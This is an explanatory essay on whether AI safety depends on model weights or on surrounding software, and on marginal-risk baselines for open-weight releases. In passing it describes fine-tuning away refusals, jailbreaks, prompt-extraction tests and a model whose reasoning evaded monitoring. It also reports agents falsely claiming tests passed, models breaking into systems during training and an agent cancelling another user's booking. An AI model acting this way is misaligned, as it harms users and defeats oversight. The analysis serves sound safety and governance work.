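# Evaluating whether an AI system's safety depends on its model weights or on the surrounding software

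## The parts of an AI system and what a weight release hands over

An AI product such as a chat assistant consists of a trained model and the software around it. The model contains what training produced. The surrounding software controls what reaches the model, which tools it can use and what goes back to the user. Developers commonly test the safety of the whole product. When a developer then publishes the model for anyone to download, some of the software is released with it and the rest stays on the developer's servers. A good test result for the product may therefore be weak evidence of how safe the model is alone. To find out, evaluators need to measure separately what each part adds to safety and to dangerous capability.

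The developer publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training and which determine how it turns input into output. The language model gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights, which fit on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Most such releases leave out the training code and data, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

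A system is the weights together with everything that surrounds them in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Under the EU's AI Act, a model likewise needs further components, such as a user interface, to count as a system. But in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and technical documents and found the boundary unclear. They propose that the model should include only the trained numbers and their architecture, which is the exact specification of the calculations that use those numbers.

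Companies use the terms more loosely. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product. OpenAI has published "system cards" since GPT-4, but went back to "model card" for gpt-oss because other people would be building the systems. Readers have to check whether the safety scores in such a document describe the model or the system.

### One request through a chat assistant

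Suppose a chat assistant with web search runs on its developer's servers. A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and whether anyone has been hurt by mixing them this year.

The message first reaches an input filter. A filter, also called a classifier, is a separate program, often a smaller model, that blocks or reroutes harmful inputs or outputs. It would probably let this question through, but it should stop a request for help gassing a room. The filter adds nothing to what the assistant can do, and it makes the assistant slightly less useful when it mistakenly stops a legitimate request, such as one from a chemistry teacher.

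Next, the software places the question below the system prompt, a block of standing instructions from whoever runs the service. These instructions can require the model to give safety warnings or avoid certain subjects. The system prompt can also change how capable the model is. In the gpt-oss models, a keyword in the system prompt sets the reasoning level. OpenAI reports that the larger model, using the same weights and no tools, scored 56.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition at the low level and 95.8% at the high level.

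A few lines of system prompt can also do harm. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X. xAI blamed a faulty system prompt, not the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), xAI said it had run ablations, which means removing one component at a time and measuring what changes. It identified three passages, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". This is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in finding a cause it could fix by deleting text. With different weights, the same lines might not have produced such remarks.

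The model then uses its weights to compute, from the system prompt and the question, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The assistant learned about bleach and ammonia in pre-training, the long first stage of training on very large amounts of text. A later stage usually includes refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests. Refusal training changes the same weights that store the chemistry, so there is no separate refusal file that a developer could lock or a user could delete.

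Software outside the weights picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the weights again until the answer is complete. Sampling settings control how it picks. A low "temperature" favours the most likely token, while a high one allows rarer choices, which can make answers more varied or worse. This variation matters for safety because a model that refuses a request 99 times in 100 still answers it once, and a person who can run the model without limits can keep trying.

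The weights alone can only produce text, so they can request a search for this year's accidents but cannot run it. A scaffold is the software that lets a model plan, call tools and work in many steps. Here it runs the search, pastes the retrieved pages into the input and calls the weights again. Many people use "harness" for the same thing, but Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, use "scaffold" for the part that plans and proposes actions and "harness" for the part that controls tools, permissions and network access.

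How much tools add depends on the task. At the high reasoning level, tools raised gpt-oss-120b's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from 14.9% to 19.0%, but raised its AIME score only from 95.8% to 96.6%.

Tools also increase the harm a mistake can do. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking service did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and the agent cancelled the one at the front of the queue and could not restore it. Without access to the booking service, a model with the same weights could only have described how to do this.

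An output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. This second check is useful because an innocent-looking question sometimes draws a harmful answer. When a model writes out its reasoning first, any of that text shown to users needs checking too. For example, OpenAI left the reasoning text of gpt-oss unrestricted and advises developers to filter, moderate or summarise it before showing it to users.

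Account checks and logging help a developer spot patterns across requests. Forty questions in an evening about gases and ventilation might suggest misuse where one question about cleaning products would not, but the developer can see that pattern only if it keeps records and can tie them to an account. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. None of these controls makes any single answer more capable.

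### Training data and run-time data

The answer about cleaning products draws on two kinds of data. Training data shaped the weights, and its effect remains in them. Run-time data, such as the pages the search returned, enters with the request and does not change the weights. Sun and colleagues therefore assign training data to the model and run-time data to the system.

They also illustrate the consequences of this difference with Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority imposed the ban over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then ran on. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these applied to the service and may not have changed anything already encoded in the weights.

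Weights are an unreliable store of facts. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b without browsing answered 16.8% of questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. OpenAI notes that browsing tends to reduce such errors, so someone who wants reliable details, for a good purpose or a bad one, may get more from weights plus a document collection than from weights alone.

A developer can also keep material out of training. OpenAI filtered the pre-training data of gpt-oss for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. If the filtering works, the released weights lack that knowledge. Filtering does not prevent the model from using the missing information if someone supplies it at run time, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues caution in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese model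 developer Z.AI.

### What the new holder receives

The table takes the position of a person who has downloaded the weights and runs them on their own hardware.

| Component | Does it travel with the weights? | Can the new holder switch it off? | Can the new holder replace it with their own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills from training | Yes | No simple switch; further training can weaken them | Yes, by further training or by choosing another model |
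| Refusal training | Yes, inside the weights | Yes, by modifying the weights | Yes, by training in different rules |
| Gaps left by filtered training data | Yes, as missing knowledge | Not directly | The holder can try to fill them by training or with run-time documents |
| System prompt | No, unless the developer publishes the text | Yes | Yes, with any text |
| Sampling settings | At most as recommended values | Yes | Yes |
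| Input and output filters on the developer's servers | No | They are already absent | Yes, if the holder wants filters |
| Filter published beside the weights | Only as an optional extra | Yes, by not running it | Yes |
| Scaffold and tools | No, apart from any code the developer publishes | Yes | Yes, including with stronger ones |
| Retrieved documents | No | Yes | Yes, with any collection |
| Logging and monitoring | No | They are already absent | Yes, but the records go to the holder |
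| Account checks and rate limits | No | They are already absent | Yes, for the holder's own users |

Safety training still applies after the weights are released, and so does data filtering, because knowledge that never entered the weights is missing from every copy. Tse and colleagues write that only safety training continues to apply, which is a little too strict, since their framework also rates data filtering among the most durable defences. Refusal training is easier to undo than data filtering, sometimes with a small number of training examples. One capable team can remove the refusals and upload the altered model for everyone else. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned (trained further) to disable safeguards.

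Whoever holds the weights decides whether to run a filter. Casper and colleagues consider it very valuable to publish filters alongside the weights, but also call them trivial to disable. A company that puts gpt-oss behind a customer-service page has good reason to run a filter, while a person who wants help with a crime will leave it out. A test showing that the filter works is therefore evidence about the company's system, but provides almost none about the other person's.

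A weight release also hands over control of the system prompt. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system instructions over the application developer's, and the developer's over the user's. The training worked imperfectly. In a test where user messages were written to extract a phrase that the system message had forbidden, gpt-oss-120b withheld it in 78.0% of cases, compared with 91.7% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. On a hosted service, this ranking helps the host enforce limits on users. Anyone who downloads the weights can write the system message, and the model is trained to put those instructions first, whatever they are.

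Scaffolds are fairly easy to obtain. OpenAI published basic reference versions of the gpt-oss browsing and Python tools, and a holder of the weights can extend them or write others. The holder can therefore restore the capability the scaffold added without restoring the filters and monitoring that made the product safer. So a test of the bare weights, without tools, can understate the danger, as can a test of the guarded product.

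Written rules do not replace the missing controls. Developers often publish a use policy with the weights, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* describes such policies as often missing or vague, and generally unenforceable unless they are part of a binding licence. Access rules do not replace the controls either, because the weights are broadly accessible by definition, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes.

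### Published and stolen copies

A developer can turn a closed model into an open one at any time, but cannot do the reverse. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people were downloading that model from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could take down the file, but people could still use and share the copies they already had.

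Corrections to open weights are limited in the same way, because they help only the users who choose to install them, whereas a host can repair a fault for all its users at once. The old weights also remain available to people with newer tools. A safety assessment done at release covers only the scaffolds and modification methods that exist at the time, and later ones may draw more capability from the same weights.

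Toh and Jain's argument about published weights also applies to stolen ones, because in both cases the developer loses its controls over a copy once somebody else holds it. Fewer people may have a stolen copy, at least at first, but an intruder who reaches the weights may also find system prompts and tool code that the developer would have kept back from a release. The developer may also have relied on filters to cover weaknesses in the model's refusals, never expecting the weights to run without them. A company with no plans to publish its weights therefore still has a reason to test them without the surrounding components.

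## Whether safety can be a property of the weights

Testing the weights alone makes most sense if weights can be safe or unsafe in themselves. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, weights cannot be. They were writing mainly about misuse, and they compare a model nobody can misuse to a computer nobody can use for bad things. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied that safety is sometimes a property of the model.

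### The argument from context

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that an output's harm depends on how someone uses it. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link or attachment, reads like any other email. It may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, but the malicious content is on the page behind the link.

The model often cannot see this context, because a user can ask for a persuasive email without showing it the web page. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes the same limit in safety training. A model has to infer the real-world setting of a request from text the user writes, so the user can invent a reassuring setting or work up to the real request over several turns.

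An adversary can also split a task into harmless parts. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, restates their argument with the example of an attacker who scans social media profiles, picks out targets, writes each a personal message and then uses the passwords they give away. Only the attacker's code connects these steps. An adversary can produce disinformation in a similar way. The 2024 essay cites research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise news stories accurately, and the adversary could add the misleading part afterwards.

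Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that making the model safe cannot by itself prevent misuse. A model that refused every request that might serve a crime would also refuse much ordinary work, and a more lenient model would help with some crimes. They would put the main defences where attackers use the outputs. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

A developer could instead give the model more context, such as access to the user's personal information. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this would help a model judge intent, but it would break the basic computer security rule of giving each program only the access it needs, and it would expose the data to theft. With open weights, a further problem is that the person running the model decides what context it gets.

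Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions to their argument in their 2024 essay. Child sexual abuse imagery is harmful however it is used, so a model can refuse to produce it without knowing the context. They say the same of reproducing memorised copyrighted text. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example because a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nudity instead, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile trade because users lose much less from a ban on nude images than they would from a ban on emails. They also think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures that don't involve misuse.

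### O'Keefe's reply

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with a number of these points but rejects the general claim. Some safety measures make sense at the model level, and others at the level of the system or the setting where people use it. Choosing the best level takes skill and careful thought, and O'Keefe sees no use in blanket statements that rule out either. *Position* (2026) takes a similar view of limits on what a model can do. It recommends combining controls on training data, weights and the running system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

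The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no change to a model can guarantee that nobody will misuse it. O'Keefe claims that such a change can sometimes reduce harm. Both claims can be true, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor themselves credited alignment training with reducing harmful outputs and making casual misuse harder.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker on releasing weights. They suggest that if defences must sit outside the model, open and closed releases may not differ much in safety. This holds for an email scanner, which the recipient's mail provider runs whichever model wrote the message, but not for a filter on the developer's servers, which doesn't cover downloaded copies. They do acknowledge that open release loses one such defence, since the developer of a closed model can monitor queries for misuse, which they consider far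 easier than building safety into the model itself.

Many safety engineers would side with Narayanan and Kapoor. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites the engineer Nancy Leveson's principle that safety emerges from a whole system and never from a single component. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to treat the AI parts of a system as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. They also want regulators to focus on the deployed system and its application.

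This approach suits a self-driving car, because its makers can specify the roads, speed limits and weather it has to handle. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls such work "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety concerns general-purpose models before anyone has chosen a particular application. A developer about to publish weights has to work upstream, at least in part, because it cannot inspect systems that other people have not built yet.

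### Three cases

Phishing fits the argument from context well. The email is harmless by itself, the model need not see the link, and the attacker can keep the steps separate. But keeping them separate takes some work. If the attacker gives the whole campaign to one agent, that agent has enough context to recognise the fraud, and a refusal might stop the attempt.

Some dangerous requests are easier to recognise because the model does not have to guess the user's purpose. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a software flaw by attacking it. These refusals also hinder people who defend software, and OpenAI plans less restrictive safeguards to allow more defensive work.

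The argument is harder to defend for a model that never learned the protocol for making a pathogen because its developer filtered such material out of the training data. The model cannot give the protocol to a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, so the terrorist gains nothing by hiding why they are asking. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* presents this kind of filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, whereas refusal training and input filters only suppress knowledge the model already has. This case supports O'Keefe, because the developer has made the model safer by changing what its weights contain.

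The protection is narrow, however, since someone could still supply the missing protocol at run time. *Position* also lists "compositional generalization" as an open problem, roughly the worry that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, beyond having a protocol, attackers must obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or infecting themselves, and spread the result. Most of the questions attackers would ask along the way are general biology questions that the filtered model could still answer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend screening synthetic biology orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, which work whichever model an attacker uses.

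When an agent deceives its user, the user is the victim and has no reason to hide anything. For example, a coding agent might report that a program passed all its tests when the agent never ran them. The record of what the agent did is normally already in the model's input, so the model has the context it needs to report accurately, and better training can help directly. In an OpenAI test of misleading claims that models make about their own capabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2% and Astra 4.2%, where lower is better. Some of those claims may have been mistakes rather than deception, but both can mislead a user.

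The surrounding software still affects how much damage a false report does. The report does little harm if the scaffold reruns the tests, but it could do serious harm if the scaffold sends the code straight into a payment system. Lu and Bengio distinguish failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the scaffold, permissions and oversight through which it acts. New weights can also make an outside safeguard less effective. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

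### Making the question measurable

Let R(w, s) be the expected amount of one particular harm when a particular actor uses weights w with surrounding components s. Everything outside the system, such as email scanners and controls on laboratory materials, stays the same. Evaluators can seldom measure the harm itself, so they usually measure a substitute, such as the share of test tasks that end in a harmful action.

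Safety depends on a component if replacing that component while holding the rest fixed changes R. It can depend on both the weights and the surrounding components. To test the weights, an evaluator compares R(w, s) with R(w′, s), where w′ is a different set of weights. To test the surrounding components, the evaluator compares R(w, s) with R(w, s′).

Measuring harm from the combination of weights and surrounding software is important because improving the parts does not always reduce harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. The levee failure led to a new flood control system costing $14.5 billion, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm.

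OpenAI's announcement contains a small example of both comparisons. OpenAI ran two models as agents on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, with and without AutoReview, a safeguard that can block an agent's actions. The table shows the failure rates.

| Weights | Without AutoReview | With AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Replacing Sol with Astra lowers the failure rate by 19.6 percentage points without AutoReview, but by only 2.5 points with it. Adding AutoReview removes about four fifths of Sol's failures and a quarter of Astra's. Safety on this test depends on both the weights and AutoReview, but no single number gives the contribution of either, because switching to Astra and adding AutoReview each prevent fewer failures when the other change has already been made. The comparison may also overstate Astra's advantage if OpenAI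 picked tasks on which older models had failed.

These figures describe agents that cause harm nobody asked for. They do not show what would happen if someone switched AutoReview off and retrained the weights to misbehave. Evaluating a weight release requires a stricter standard, under which safety is a property of the weights to the extent that R stays low for every w and s a realistic actor could choose.

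To apply it, let W be the set of all versions of the weights that the actor could make from the released ones, including the unchanged original, and let S be the set of all surrounding components the actor could put together. The evaluator estimates the largest R(w, s) for any w in W and any s in S. This differs from testing whether safety depends on a feature of the weights. For example, refusal training can lower R for the original weights, so safety depends on it. But if the actor can train the refusals away, W also contains a version without them, and the largest R may be as high as if the developer had never added any.

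A model can meet the stricter standard without any safeguards if it lacks the dangerous ability. For some harms, then, the safety of the weights depends largely on what the model can do. OpenAI tested whether its models could write exploits for software flaws from the previous three months, and the score rose from 5.5% for Sol to 39.0% for Astra. If both sets of weights became public, Astra's would warrant much more caution about exploits, however well both models refused.

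The word "realistic" is also needed because an actor with unlimited money and skill could turn any weights into a dangerous model by training them almost from scratch, and every release would fail. Evaluators therefore have to state a budget, skill level and time period. They also have to define "low", usually by comparing R with what the same actor could do without the release (the marginal risk).

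### Why one product can have several answers

Whether safety is a property of the weights can depend on the actor, even when the harm and the released weights stay the same. A person with no laboratory training who downloads the model whose developer filtered out the pathogen protocol, and runs it in a simple chat program, can change very little. If the model cannot recite the protocol under any prompt that person is likely to try, safety against that harm is a property of the weights. A funded team of biologists could add research papers and train the model further. For them R may be much higher, and the remaining protection would come mostly from controls on materials.

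The answer can also depend on what the actor can modify. When a company hosts an image model that refuses all nudity, its customers can try different requests but cannot retrain the model, so the refusal may hold up fairly well. Someone who downloads the same weights can try to train the refusal away. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar qualification when they say that developers can try to enforce such a ban in the model, "at least for closed models".

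Whether safety can be a property of the weights also depends on the harm. A phisher can use almost any weights that write good emails, so refusals add little, and most of the protection has to come from account monitoring and email scanners. A business that runs a coding agent, however, normally wants truthful reports and has no reason to train honesty out of it. If the reports stay accurate across the scaffolds such businesses use, much of the safety belongs to the weights. This would not hold for a fraudster who ran the same weights with instructions to mislead customers.

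All of these harms could arise from a single general-purpose assistant. An evaluator therefore cannot say whether its safety lies in the model or in the system without first naming the harm, the actor and the changes that actor can make.

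## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the marginal risk of a release as how far it raises the risk to society above what existing models and other technologies already pose. The baseline is the alternative that evaluators compare the release with. Someone planning a fraud or an attack can already use search engines, textbooks and other AI models. If new weights only let such people do what they could do before, publishing them adds little risk of misuse.

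Absolute risk is the total risk, including whatever existed before. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that evaluators often prefer to estimate marginal risk because comparing two options is usually easier. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their total probability.

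### Six steps for assessing a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method that much of the later work on marginal risk cites. They based it on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies it to one kind of misuse at a time. For phishing, the steps would go roughly as follows:

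1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies who would send the emails, what resources they have and how they would use the model, since a lone fraudster and a state-backed group work differently.
2. Describe the existing risk without open-weight models. People wrote convincing phishing emails long before language models could.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
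4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences. If filters catch machine-written emails as readily as human ones, open weights may add very little.
5. Consider how hard it would be to defend against the added risk. Defenders may be able to improve their filters, possibly with the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly attackers will adapt and how cheap the model will become to run.

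Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search for security flaws. Attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models. Keeping a model on a monitored service might not have helped much, because a request to find flaws in a program can be legitimate.

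They judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual intimate images. Such fakes were not new, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people could fine-tune open-weight image models to depict a specific person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, users with no expertise could run it on a laptop. There were already real victims. Developers of closed image models could enforce restrictions that users of open ones could easily remove.

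Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Some work on biological weapons, for example, showed that open-weight models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was available online. They concluded that the research was insufficient to show how much open-weight models added to most of these risks, not that the risks were small.

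### What has changed since 2024

Developers have begun to make some of the missing comparisons. OpenAI deliberately trained versions of gpt-oss for misuse and compared them with other open and closed models. But Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and other models. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

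The low rating for vulnerability detection is now a weak guide because it was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Since then, OpenAI's models have become much better at writing exploits. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training. These were closed models, and writing an exploit is a different task from finding a flaw. Still, open-weight models tend to reach similar capabilities some months later, so analysts would need to repeat the assessment for each new generation.

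### Three baselines, three answers

Suppose a developer sells access to a model through a service guarded by filters and account checks, and is thinking of publishing the weights. The marginal risk of publishing them can be measured against at least three baselines.

If the developer compares the release with its own guarded service, the difference in risk includes everything the filters and account checks were preventing. That can be a lot when much of the product's safety comes from outside the weights. Much of that difference disappears if the developer compares the release with the best open-weight model already available, because anyone can run the older model without filters. A comparison with web search measures what the new model adds over ordinary tools, including help that earlier AI models could already give.

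The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a moderately skilled person attempts a certain cyberattack, and each attempt succeeds 1.0% of the time with web search and other existing tools. The success rate is 1.2% with the guarded service and 3.0% with the released weights, if the refusals are removed and the person's own tools are attached. An older open-weight model, modified in the same way, would give a rate of 2.8%.

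| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | Success rate with the released weights | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and other existing tools | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 percentage points |
| Guarded service | 1.2% | 3.0% | 1.8 points |
| Existing open-weight model | 2.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 points |

All three subtractions are correct, but they measure different things. To decide whether to publish the weights today, the developer needs to know what attackers could do if the weights stayed private. Let *b* be the highest success rate the person can reach with anything already available, and *n* the rate with the released weights. The release then adds *n* − *b*, or nothing if *n* is lower, since the person can keep using the old tools. Without the older open-weight model, *b* is 1.2% and the release adds 1.8 percentage points, but with it, *b* is 2.8% and the release adds 0.2 points.

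The comparison with web search is more useful to a government that wants to know how much AI has changed the overall danger. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends that developers use standard tools such as web search as a baseline. It warns against comparing a new model with every available model, because some widely available ones lack adequate safeguards and can already cause significant harm.

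A baseline can also change soon after a release. If a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, the developer might argue that its own release adds 1.8 points for only a few months. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies count models their competitors are expected to release, each could act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The same paper recommends stating increases in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people. Similarly, an increase of 1.8 points from the release might be tolerable for a minor fraud but unacceptable for a pandemic, so the figure is incomplete without the number of attempts and the harm each success would do.

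Small differences are also hard to measure. An evaluator would need about 1,000 attempts with each option to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.2% and 3.0% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the difference between 2.8% and 3.0% would take about 110,000 attempts with each. A developer that compares its model with a strong open-weight one will therefore often detect no difference, even if one exists. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* asks developers to identify at least "substantial" increases, which it defines as greater than detectable. Under this definition, a developer can make an increase less than substantial by running a smaller test. Reporting the range of increases that the results cannot rule out would make this much harder.

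### Why the release must be tested at its worst

In the invented example, a developer that tested only its finished product would compare 1.2% with 1.0% and report an increase of 0.2 percentage points over web search. That figure would fairly describe the service, but it would miss nine tenths of the 2.0-point increase from the weights, because people who download them don't have to use the service's filters.

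The figure for the release should therefore come from the worst-case configuration, the most harmful system a given actor could realistically build from the weights. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend assessing a hosted product as its provider runs it, but an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could make it do through further training. They would therefore treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one.

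Developers rarely publish all the figures this requires. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test their models both with and without safeguards. Tests with safeguards do not show how much risk would remain if those safeguards failed. Releasing the weights always removes the safeguards that run on the company's servers.

The baseline needs equally careful testing. Evaluators will overstate what the release adds if they remove the new model's refusals but leave the older open-weight model's in place, and understate it if they give the older model better tools. The guarded service also needs testing by a serious attacker who tries jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and any fine-tuning the service allows. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that a closed release is safe just because it is closed. If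 jailbreaks raised the guarded service's rate from 1.2% to 2.5%, publishing the weights would add only 0.5 percentage points over the service.

The worst case also depends on who is attacking. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on one computer, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. More skilled groups can share altered weights, so a test of what ordinary users can do should include the altered versions likely to appear online.

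Tse and colleagues also propose lighter checks for open-weight models whose capabilities are well below those of the best closed ones. This saves effort on weak models, but the baseline for misuse should be what attackers can actually obtain, which is less than the best closed model's full capability when its safeguards work. Suppose a closed model would give the attacker in the example a 6% success rate with no safeguards, but only 1.2% through its guarded service. An open-weight model that gives 3.0% is well below the closed one in capability, yet its release still adds 1.8 percentage points to the attacker's success rate if the attacker has nothing better than the guarded service.

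### What success rates leave out

The 0.2-point answer assumes that every attacker would otherwise use the older open-weight model. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that this kind of argument depends on, and they doubt that all three hold in practice.

Attackers have to know that the other model can help them and be able to switch to it without much trouble. Some may find a downloaded model hard to run. Suppose half the attackers in the example use the older open-weight model and the other half use the guarded service because they have never heard of the older model. Their average success rate is 2.0%. If the new release gets enough publicity that all of them switch to it, the average rises to 3.0%. The release has then added 1.0 percentage points, five times the increase estimated by comparing the two open-weight models.

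The third condition is that using both models together gives attackers no further advantage. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, because models with different strengths can sometimes do together what neither could do alone. For example, one model might plan an attack well while another writes better code. Evaluators who test each model separately would miss this.

A release can also increase the number of attempts. At a 2.8% success rate, 1,000 attempts a year produce 28 successes. If a model that is easier to use raises the rate to 3.0% and leads to another 200 attempts, there are 36 successes. The higher success rate accounts for only two of the eight extra successes.

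The argument applies even less well to accidents. A model that gives bad health advice can harm people who would never have used a competitor's equally bad model. Williams and colleagues expect such harms to grow with the number of people exposed, so the existence of one such model does little to justify releasing another.

### Small increases that add up

Under a rule based only on marginal risk, releases that each pass can add up to a risk that nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose the invented attack succeeds 1.0% of the time at first, and developers may publish any weights that add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the success rate of the best option then available. Ten increasingly capable models are released in turn, each adding 0.2 points. All ten pass, but together they triple the success rate to 3.0%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns in general terms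 that successive releases can have this effect.

The choice of baseline determines whether anyone notices risk that builds up over several releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Measured against a fixed starting point of 1.0%, the third release would bring the total increase to 0.6 points and fail the 0.5-point limit. With a post-AI baseline, the starting point moves up after every release, so earlier increases are not counted. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they did not use a consistent baseline.

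Some policies allow companies to relax their own safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors:

- Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also press the US government to regulate.
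- OpenAI reserved a similar option, but only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.
- Meta counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, two equally dangerous models could each escape this label because the other exists.

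Google DeepMind also introduced such a provision, so *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it a lower score for how it defines acceptable risk.

These companies reasonably argue that a costly safeguard may achieve little if attackers can use another model. But Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can check whether this is so, because companies know little about their competitors' safeguards and have trouble measuring even their own models' capabilities. A competitor's published weights are easier to test than its private service, although testing them still takes skill and effort. Published weights also cannot be withdrawn, so one careless release could give other companies a lasting reason to lower their standards.

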